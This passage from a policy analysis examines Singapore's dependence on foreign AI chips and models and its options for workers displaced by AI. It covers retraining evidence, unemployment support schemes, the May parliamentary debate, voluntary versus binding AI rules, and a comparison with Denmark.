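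A reserve for essential services would be far smaller. If each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including cooling and its share of other equipment, 1,000 chips would use 2 megawatts, less than 1 per cent of the planned addition. At an assumed US$40,000 each, they would cost US$40 million, excluding buildings and staff, and could run 125 copies of the trillion-parameter model. The difficulties are obtaining the American licence and replacing the chips when they age. Using data centres in Malaysia or Indonesia would save land, but the American rule covers both countries. *Singapore's AI bet shifts from model race to deployment* (Yu, 2026) describes "resilient access to compute" as one aim of the government's strategy. A reserve that Singapore controls would contribute more to that aim than the same number of chips in a company's building.

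Singapore could try to secure both chips and models by aligning more closely with the United States. In December 2025 it joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that cooperates on supply chains for chips and AI, but less than a year later the US government put it on a list of five countries with a high risk of diversion. Closer alignment might earn Singapore an exemption, but it might also reduce its business with China. Singapore's non-oil domestic exports to China more than doubled in the year to October. Aligning with China instead would put nearly all the AI computing in Singapore at risk.

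None of these remedies would help much if cloud companies stopped buying electronics, because spare servers would not replace a factory's lost orders. Singapore can reduce that risk only by selling other products to other customers, which takes years.

### Do suppliers need Singapore as much as it needs them?

Some would call this degree of dependence tolerable, because foreign companies also depend on Singapore. Chip and cloud companies need places in Asia with reliable courts, stable electricity and officials who enforce contracts. The American company Micron is expanding in Singapore with a plant that packages high-bandwidth memory for AI processors, and OpenAI is also investing there. AMRO, a research office that monitors the economies of Southeast Asia, China, Japan and South Korea, considers Singapore well placed to become a trusted AI hub. A developer that abandoned a customer like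 Singapore without warning would alarm every other country it sells to, and the American government says it wants the world to adopt American technology. The exemption in the November rule fits this argument, since it spares most of the AI computing in Singapore.

The argument is weaker than it looks, partly because it doesn't distinguish companies from their governments. Google and Nvidia may badly want to keep selling to Singapore, but the Commerce Department decides whether they can. The exemption also depends on who owns the company. It covers American companies that operate in Singapore, which is good for jobs and tax revenue, but not the Singaporean companies that would most like their own computing.

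The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1945 that trade gives a country power over a partner that would find the trade harder to replace. Losing Singapore would inconvenience a large American cloud company, but the company could expand in Japan or Australia instead, whereas Singapore could not replace Nvidia at any price. Micron's plant gives Singapore some influence, because memory is scarce and factories take a long time to move, but using that influence would mean harming a company that Singapore spent years attracting.

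Singapore's role as a hub also creates some of the danger. Goods, invoices and companies of many nationalities pass through it, which makes it useful to suppliers but also a natural place to look for smuggled chips. Better enforcement can reduce the suspicion, but the trade that causes it will remain. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) suggests that the November rule could end the data centre boom across Southeast Asia. That may be too pessimistic for Singapore itself, because much of its capacity is exempt.

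Singapore can probably tolerate its dependence on ordinary cloud services and chatbots, because suppliers want the business and customers can prepare substitutes. Its reliance on a few companies' AI spending is riskier, but that spending also brings in a great deal of income, and no government would give that up to avoid a slump that may not come. Being a trusted hub protects Singapore least when it comes to access to the newest models, and it did not get the government access to Mythos in the spring.

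## Policy choices for a small, exposed economy

Singapore can decide how hard to push its firms to adopt AI, what to offer people who lose work, and what to require of companies that operate there, but it cannot make Nvidia sell it chips or control when the next frontier model appears. Other small trading states faced similar choices long before AI, and many built large welfare states.

### Adaptation and compensation

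In *Small States in World Markets* (1985), the political scientist Peter Katzenstein studied seven small European democracies, including Austria, Denmark and Switzerland. A large economy could restrict imports to shift some of the cost of economic change onto foreigners, but a small one that did so would have made parts more expensive for its own exporters and invited retaliation. The seven countries therefore accepted foreign competition, moved workers and capital into new industries quickly, and compensated the people who lost out, who might otherwise have voted to close the economy. Government, employers and unions bargained continuously over the terms.

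The economist Dani Rodrik found a related pattern in *Why Do More Open Economies Have Bigger Governments?* (1998). Across more than 100 countries, governments tended to spend more where trade was larger relative to the economy, especially where export and import prices swung widely. The cause is still disputed. Rodrik argued that people who live with more risk from abroad want the state to absorb some of it. Alberto Alesina and Romain Wacziarg argued the same year that small countries trade more and also spread fixed costs, such as embassies, over fewer taxpayers, so their governments look large for reasons unrelated to risk.

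Singapore is an exception to the pattern. Its government spends less than a fifth of gross domestic product (GDP) despite the country's enormous trade, while Denmark's spends nearly half. This is partly because Singapore protects its citizens in ways that barely show in annual spending. More than three-quarters of residents live in state-built flats, and most own them. Workers and employers pay into the Central Provident Fund, a compulsory savings scheme for retirement, housing and health care. The government can also draw on its reserves in a crisis, as it did in 2020 to subsidise wages during the pandemic.

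Foreign workers also cushion residents from job losses. In 2020 the number of foreigners in work fell by about 180,000, while the number of residents in work rose slightly. This is unlikely to work as well against AI, because residents hold many of the office jobs that AI can do. Emergency wage subsidies suit a pandemic, after which the old jobs return, but they are a poor model for AI because a payroll clerk whose occupation is disappearing needs a different job.

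Singapore has a version of Katzenstein's bargaining called tripartism, in which government, employers and unions settle labour policy together. But Ng Chee Meng, who heads the union congress, is also an MP for the governing party. Unions therefore have early access to ministers, though they are less likely than an independent movement to refuse a bad offer.

### Paying for adoption

Singapore's first national AI strategy, in 2019, focused on projects in education, health care, logistics, security and municipal services. The second, in 2023, came after ChatGPT appeared and put more emphasis on general capacity, with plans to invest more than S$1 billion in computing, talent and industry. The 2026 budget added national AI missions in advanced manufacturing, finance, health care and connectivity (ports, airports and logistics).

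A year-long review of economic strategy, which finished in June, concluded that Singapore should become a trusted place to develop, test and use AI, and need not compete to build the biggest frontier model (Tan, 2026, *Economic review wraps up with call for Singapore to adapt faster*). It recommended helping leading firms transform themselves completely, as "AI champions" for others to copy. Trade associations would coordinate demand and data among smaller firms so that those firms could share tools.

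The budget also lets firms deduct 400 per cent of the first S$50,000 they spend on AI in each of the tax years 2027 and 2028. At the 17 per cent corporate tax rate, a firm that spends the full amount saves S$34,000 in tax, compared with S$8,500 under an ordinary deduction. The state therefore pays about half the cost on top of the usual relief. The relief is the same whether a clinic buys software to help its nurses or an insurer buys software to replace its clerks.

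The government says it has spent over S$10 billion on the workforce in five years. In July 2026 it merged its skills and job-placement agencies. Since 16 September, Singaporeans who enrol in selected AI courses have received six months of free access to premium AI tools, and a new Tripartite Jobs Council coordinates job redesign and training, according to gov.sg's *How Singaporean Workers Are Supported Through the AI Transition* (2026). In October the government extended its mid-career training support to 140 more programmes, according to CNA's *SkillsFuture mid-career support to cover 140 more training programmes* (2026).

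These measures are meant to keep Prime Minister Lawrence Wong's promise in February that Singapore would not have "jobless growth", reported in The Online Citizen's *Singapore will avoid jobless growth amid AI push, says Lawrence Wong* (2026). The government's guide for workers defines success partly as raising productivity without raising unemployment. That test is too easy, because a graduate who gives up on an office career and delivers food counts as employed. Tan See Leng, by then a trade minister, was more careful in August. Liang (2026), in *AI will drive Singapore’s economic growth, but may not fuel job creation*, quotes him as saying that Singapore can no longer assume growth will create "the same number, the same type, or the same range of jobs". He proposed "career bridges" to help exposed workers move into other occupations.

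### What retraining has achieved

The government's strategy depends on retraining, but the usual evidence for it is weaker than it seems. According to the Ministry of Manpower's *Written Answer to PQ on Effectiveness of SkillsFuture programmes* (2026), about nine in ten people on the Career Conversion Programme stayed employed for at least two years afterwards, and about seven in ten earned more than in their last job. But employers hire participants before the training starts, so these figures cover only people whom an employer had already chosen.

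The Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Impact Evaluation of Workforce Singapore's Place-And-Train Career Conversion Programme* (2025) is better evidence because it estimated what difference the programme made. Because of the programme, participants' wages were 2.5 per cent higher in the first year and about 6 per cent higher in each of the next four, and their chance of staying employed rose by 3.9 percentage points. If nine in ten stay employed and the programme accounts for about four points of that, most participants would have stayed employed anyway. The benefits were greater for older workers and for people outside professional and managerial jobs, so the programme seems to do less for many of the people AI is expected to affect.

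Economists at the Ministry of Trade and Industry have compared other trainees with similar people who did not train. Their 2018 research covered vocational qualifications, and a later study covered post-diploma courses (Ministry of Trade and Industry, 2024).

| Training | Effect on pay |
|---|---|
| Single vocational modules | 0.8% higher in the following year |
| Full vocational qualifications | 5.8% higher in the following year |
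| Post-diploma courses | 4.6% to 10.8% higher, or about S$300 to S$540 a month |
| Career Conversion Programme | 2.5% higher in the first year, then about 6% |

Long courses that lead to a recognised qualification pay off, but short ones have little effect. The Institute for Adult Learning (2025) also found that structured training alone does not significantly raise wages, and that its effect depends on people's education and on whether jobs require the skill. These findings should worry Singapore's government, which lists more than 1,600 AI-related courses, many of them probably short.

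In courses for people who don't yet have a job, about half of trainees find work within six months. That is slightly below the rate for all retrenched residents, though the comparison is unfair if the trainees had already been out of work for longer. The controlled studies show that Singapore can teach people skills that employers want. But everyone in those studies trained before AI agents were in common use, so the results don't show whether employers will continue to want those skills.

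### Three ways to pay people

Singapore's closest equivalent to an unemployment benefit is the SkillsFuture Jobseeker Support scheme, which began in April 2025. Before it opened, Tan told Parliament that it was a way to nudge people into looking for work, not social assistance or unemployment insurance (Seow, 2024, *Jobseekers support not 'insurance' but 'nudge' for 'positive job-seeking behaviour'*). It pays S$6,000 over six months: S$1,500 in the first month, S$1,250 in the second, S$1,000 in the third and S$750 in each of the last three. Applicants must have lost their job involuntarily, have earned no more than S$5,000 a month on average over the previous year, and live in a home below a certain value.

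Few people receive Jobseeker Support. About 7,200 applied in the first five months, and the government turned down around 60 per cent (The Star, *Over 7,200 Singaporeans apply for Jobseeker Support scheme*, 2025). Only about a fifth of the professionals, managers and technicians aged 45 to 59 who were laid off in 2023 and 2024 would have qualified (Ministry of Manpower, *Written Answer to PQ on Retrenched resident PMETs aged 45 to 59*, 2026). Fewer than half of that age group found work within six months in 2025. By July 2026 the scheme had supported 5,700 people. Even if all of them had received the maximum, payments would have totalled S$34 million over 16 months, which is small compared with the roughly S$2 billion a year the government spends on the local workforce.

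Gerald Giam of the Workers' Party proposed a much larger scheme in the May debate. *National AI Equity Fund* (Giam, 2026) proposes paying every adult citizen a dividend of S$500 a year, at a cost of about S$1.5 billion. A second part of the fund, costing S$1.42 billion, would pay for training at work by covering half the salary, up to a limit, of a citizen moving into a job that uses AI, for the first six months. To raise the money, Giam would add two percentage points to the tax on firms with annual profits above S$100 million and let the budget use 52.5 per cent of the expected returns on the reserves instead of 50 per cent.

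The sums roughly balance, but the tax is poorly targeted. A bank that profits from high interest rates would pay it, while an American AI company that books its profits elsewhere would not. The dividend is also small, at about a tenth of a typical month's pay, so it would do little for someone out of work for a year. Giam calls it "modest by design" and wants it to grow with the fund.

Andre Low, also of the Workers' Party, argued for redundancy insurance. It would pay 40 per cent of a worker's last salary for up to six months, with no limit on who could claim. Low (2026), in *Speech by Andre Low On An Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transition*, stresses that professionals would be covered, but a footnote caps the payment at 40 per cent of the median income. Contributions would total 0.1 per cent of salary, split between worker and employer, or about S$5 a month for someone on the median. That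 implies a median of about S$5,000 and a maximum payment of S$2,000 a month. Someone who spent six months out of work would receive:

| Last monthly salary | Jobseeker Support | Redundancy insurance |
|---|---|---|
| S$2,000 | S$6,000 | S$4,800 |
| S$4,000 | S$6,000 | S$9,600 |
| S$6,000 | Nothing | S$12,000 |
| S$10,000 | Nothing | S$12,000 |

Anyone earning less than S$2,500 would therefore be worse off if the insurance replaced the present scheme, so the two would work better together. The insurance would cover only a fifth of previous pay for a manager who had earned S$10,000.

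Could such a small contribution cover the cost? Over a year, 0.1 per cent of salary adds up to 1.2 per cent of one month's pay. A four-month claim at 40 per cent costs 160 per cent of a month's pay. The number of claims that contributions can support is therefore

1.2 ÷ 160 = 0.0075 per worker per year,

or 7.5 for every 1,000 workers. In the third quarter of 2026 firms laid off about 2 in every 1,000 employees, which would be 8 a year. The fund would roughly break even, ignoring its running costs and the extra money from high earners, whose payments are capped. It would have little left to build a reserve. If layoffs tripled, contributions would have to rise to about S$15 a month for a median earner, or the government would have to step in.

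### The May dispute, premise by premise

The speeches before May's unanimous vote contained a real disagreement about what the state owes people when AI takes their work.

| Premise | Government | Workers' Party | Evidence that would help settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gains from AI will not spread unaided | Agrees | Agrees | Wages and productivity by industry |
| Firms left alone tend to replace workers | Expects self-interest, norms and grants to restrain them | Agrees | What happens to existing staff when firms adopt AI |
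| Training gets most displaced people into good jobs | Agrees | Doubts it, especially for professionals | Trainees' later pay, against similar people who did not train |
| Payouts assume mass displacement | Agrees | Denies it | Mostly a question of logic |
| Payouts make people less likely to adapt | Implies it | Thinks security helps people take risks | Length of job search and pay afterwards |

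The government accepted the opposition's main premise. Tan See Leng told Parliament that markets alone would not guarantee good social outcomes, and Minister of State Jasmin Lau said of workers sharing in the gains that "this doesn't happen automatically" (*Speech by MOS Jasmin Lau for Parliamentary Motion on “An AI Transition”*, 2026). The two sides disagreed about how workers should receive their share. Mothership's *WP MPs' proposals for AI disruption payouts are 'pessimistic'* (2026) reported that when Giam asked how workers would get a direct share of the gains, Tan answered that it would come through real income growth. That would happen only if wages rise with productivity, and neither side had the data to show that they do.

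Tan's claim that the two payouts assume mass displacement is the weakest part of the government's case. An insurance scheme doesn't have to assume that most people will need it, and Low's contribution rate would be enough only if displacement stayed rare. The claim fits the dividend a little better, but Giam said nobody could be certain which path Singapore was on, and argued only that it should prepare for the harder one. Tan also described the equity fund as a cash payment and contrasted it with investing in people, although almost half of the money would go to training.

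Tan's stronger argument was that redistribution alone is not enough if workers are shut out of the economy. A job also brings experience and a wage that can grow, which Giam's S$500 would not replace. Preparing for the harder case also costs money, and nearly S$3 billion a year could instead fund longer support for the few thousand people who lose their jobs each quarter.

Evidence on whether payouts discourage people from adapting is mixed, and most of it comes from Europe. Arash Nekoei and Andrea Weber (2017) found that Austrians who could claim unemployment benefit for nine extra weeks took only slightly longer to find work, and their new jobs paid about 0.5 per cent more. Johannes Schmieder, Till von Wachter and Stefan Bender (2016) found that longer benefits in Germany kept people out of work for longer and slightly lowered their later pay. These small effects on pay give little reason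 to fear that six months of insurance would make Singaporeans passive, or to hope that it would lead them to much better jobs.

Low took the premise about firms from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who argues that without intervention, markets give firms too much incentive to replace people and too little to make them more productive. Lau answered that firms can automate and make their workers more productive at the same time. The port operator PSA retrained and redeployed more than 2,000 workers as it automated, and kept hiring because it was growing. But a firm with flat sales would have fewer jobs to move people into.

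Low wanted a tax credit for firms that retrain existing workers instead of laying them off, but PSA would have collected it for 2,000 people it was going to keep anyway. His other idea, an annual "AI Gains Audit", is cheaper and more useful. It would report how the gains from state-backed AI investment in the four mission sectors divide between wages and profits. The audit could not separate AI's effect from other influences on wages, but if productivity rose for several years and wages did not, ministers would have to explain why.

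Low told Parliament that 43.6 per cent of the professionals, managers and technicians laid off by late 2025 had not found work within six months, and that about four in ten retrenched workers who did find work took lower pay. But according to his footnotes, roughly three-quarters or more of degree holders are back in work within a year, which suggests that many need more time rather than a new occupation. That is an argument for longer support and, on present evidence, against expecting permanent mass unemployment.

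Jamus Lim, a third Workers' Party member, thought both sides were focusing on the wrong people. In *Speech by Jamus Lim On An Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transition* (Lim, 2026), he argued that AI had displaced few workers so far but was already slowing the hiring of new ones. About one in four recent graduates had not found full-time work. The education minister attributed the slowdown to the end of a post-pandemic hiring surge, and Lim's figures do not rule this out. If Lim is right, redundancy insurance and Jobseeker Support both miss the problem, because they help people who lose jobs rather than graduates who have never been hired. Lim wanted paid apprenticeships that lead to a job if the trainee performs reasonably well.

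The government's position has shifted since May. In November Lau, by then acting manpower minister, said it was considering giving financial support to more retrenched workers, and for longer, according to CNA's *More support for retrenched workers, longer training stints for fresh grads* (2026). EconoTimes' *Singapore Weighs Longer Jobless Aid as Re-employment Slows* (2026) reports that the share of retrenched residents back at work within six months fell from 60.7 per cent in the first quarter to 54.9 per cent in the second. Lau warned that generous aid can affect how long people stay out of work, but said the "natural answer" to longer searches was better support. Two-thirds of people on Jobseeker Support found work within six months, though the ministry thought it too early to say how much of that was due to the scheme.

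The ruling party's own MPs had pushed in the same direction. Patrick Tay asked for an income limit of S$8,400, the median for professionals, managers and executives, according to Petir's *PAP MPs call for an AI transition with no jobless growth* (2026). That would bring many more professionals into the scheme, but payments would still be fixed sums that shrink each month. Even the first would replace less than a fifth of a S$8,400 salary.

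### Voluntary rules and binding law

Singapore mostly relies on voluntary rules for AI. Its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, from January 2026, recommends that organisations set limits on an agent's access before deploying it, make named people accountable, test and monitor the agent, and tell users what it can do. A bank that ignores the framework breaks no AI law, but it may break banking or data-protection rules.

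Lau told Parliament that the government would not "legislate our way to good outcomes", but that voluntary could not mean "optional in practice". The government mainly influences firms through funding. Firms that use one job-redesign grant, for instance, have to support outcomes such as wage growth and retention. But grant conditions bind only the firms that want the grant, and a multinational closing its Singapore back office can do without one.

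A small state also has more power over local organisations that use AI than over foreign companies that develop it. If Singapore imposed a strict duty on frontier developers, they could delay releasing their models there and lose few customers, whereas the European Union's market is too large for them to leave. Hospitals, banks and employers in Singapore can't easily leave, so binding rules on how they use AI are more realistic than rules on how foreign developers train it. Companies worry about the cost of such rules, and a detailed law could be out of date within a year. These objections apply much less to a short requirement to report serious incidents.

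Singapore makes voluntary rules binding when it decides they are not enough. It had guidelines against discrimination at work for well over a decade before Parliament passed the Workplace Fairness Act in 2025. In 2024 it banned realistic fake videos of election candidates without first trying guidelines, because an election would be over before they had worked. The same reasoning suggests passing a law early where harm would be fast or hard to undo, and waiting where the government can correct mistakes later.

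Earlier notice of layoffs, which Tan asked for in May, is a simple policy option. According to People Matters, around two-thirds of workers who got help from the official retrenchment taskforce before their last day found jobs within six months, a higher share than among retrenched residents generally. Employers who give early notice may treat their staff better in other ways, so the notice may explain only part of the difference. Still, a legal deadline for giving notice would cost firms little and would not depend on any forecast about AI.

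### Denmark's different mix

Denmark has about as many people as Singapore and also depends on trade, though less heavily. Danish employers can dismiss staff fairly easily. Members of unemployment insurance funds can then claim up to 90 per cent of their earlier pay for up to two years, capped at roughly 21,000 kroner (about S$4,000) a month. In return, they have to look for work and take part in training or other programmes. As a member of the European Union, Denmark also has binding AI rules, although the duties on high-risk uses such as hiring do not apply yet.

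Denmark has generous benefits, and 42 per cent of its firms with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, the highest share in the European Union according to Eurostat. In Singapore, about 21 per cent of firms were piloting or using AI in early 2026. The surveys differ, and Denmark's lead may owe more to its digital public services than to its benefits. But the comparison counts against the idea that generous support makes people and firms reluctant to change, so a country has to choose between protecting people and adopting AI quickly.

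Denmark also has some of the best data on how AI affects wages. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. Up to the end of 2024, chatbots had no measurable effect on either, and the data ruled out average effects of more than a percent or two. Workers reported saving about 3 per cent of their time, but only 3 to 7 per cent of that gain reached their pay.

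The first result supports Singapore's government, since AI had not displaced workers even in a country that adopts it quickly. The second supports the opposition, because workers had received very little of the benefit in their wages, even though unions negotiate most people's pay in Denmark. Neither result is much evidence about the effects of agents that can do a day's work, which appeared later.

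Singapore could not copy the whole Danish system without much higher taxes. Denmark collects well over 40 per cent of GDP in tax, about three times Singapore's share. Danish governments have not always favoured longer benefits either, and in 2010 they halved the maximum period from four years to two. But Singapore could offer a longer benefit that includes professionals without Danish levels of tax. If 15,000 residents a year each received an average of S$10,000, the benefit would cost S$150 million a year, a tenth of Giam's dividend.

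### Timing policy without knowing the pace

At a conference in October, Wong said he had in mind AI being deployed at scale over a decade or so, which would leave time to retrain people and match them to new jobs (Devaraj (2026), in *S’pore seeks to be a better society enabled by AI*). He thought a faster rollout that caused massive unemployment around the world would provoke a backlash.

The scenario is plausible for the economy as a whole, because most Singaporean firms had not started using AI by early 2026. It is much less plausible for some occupations, because agents improved so quickly at software work during 2026. Programmers and junior analysts could face in two years the changes that Wong expects across the economy in ten. Singapore also controls only part of the timetable. It can slow its own grants, but a global bank will decide from London or New York when to automate its Singapore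 operations. The 400 per cent tax deduction speeds up adoption in the two years when the government knows least about its effects.

| Choice | What the government has to know | If change is slow | If change is fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidies for adoption | Whether firms need encouragement or time | Help small firms catch up | May pay for layoffs that would have happened anyway |
| Long courses for a chosen occupation | How long that occupation will keep hiring | Usually pay off | May lead to jobs that are disappearing |
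| Hiring first, training after | Which employers have vacancies now | Works | Works for fewer people |
| Income support or insurance | How many people are out of work, and for how long | Costs little | Costs more as need grows |
| Equity fund | How gains divide between wages and profits | Adds little | Helps only if the dividend grows a great deal |
| Detailed AI law | Which abilities will matter in several years | Can wait for evidence | May be out of date on arrival |
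| Duty to report incidents and layoffs | Very little | Produces few reports | Gives early warning |

Retraining needs the longest forecast. If a part-time course costs S$9,000 in fees and lost time and raises pay by S$300 a month, in line with the better results in the table of training effects, it takes 30 months of work to pay for itself. David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber (2018) reviewed more than 200 evaluations of job programmes around the world and found that average effects were close to zero in the first year but grew after two or three years. An official who approves a two-year course in bookkeeping is relying on a forecast of what AI will be able to do, and what employers will let it do, about five years from now. That official needs advice from people who read model evaluations, but the agency that funds courses doesn't usually employ them.

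Income support needs almost no forecast, because it responds to job losses that have already happened. The Workers' Party calls redundancy insurance an "automatic stabiliser" for this reason (Mothership, 2026). Jobseeker Support would work the same way if more people could get it. Programmes in which an employer hires first also work reasonably well whether automation is fast or slow, since a firm will not hire someone for a job it is about to automate. If vacancies fell sharply, these programmes would need the hiring subsidies that Lim and Giam propose.

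The equity fund is harder to judge. In a slow transition, it would make a small annual payment that Singapore could do without. In a fast one, having an institution already in place for sharing profits would matter a great deal, but a S$500 payment would be far too small, and raising it tenfold would cost S$15 billion a year. Rather than pay everyone from the start, Singapore could prepare more cheaply by setting up the legal framework now and tying the size of the dividend to the share of national income that goes to wages.

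The government could strengthen the adoption subsidies by allowing the full deduction only to firms that keep or redeploy most of the affected staff, and an ordinary deduction to the rest. Small firms would complain about the paperwork, so the condition might apply only to firms above a certain size. Some firms would still receive the full deduction for keeping people they never meant to dismiss.

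Ministers could also decide in advance how support will change if the labour market gets worse. In the United States, unemployment benefits automatically last longer in a state when its unemployment rate rises past set levels. Singapore could extend Jobseeker Support from six months to nine whenever fewer than 55 per cent of retrenched residents find work within six months for two quarters in a row. The extension would not depend on proof that AI was the cause. The figure for the second quarter of 2026 was 54.9 per cent, so another result below 55 per cent in the third would have triggered the extension.
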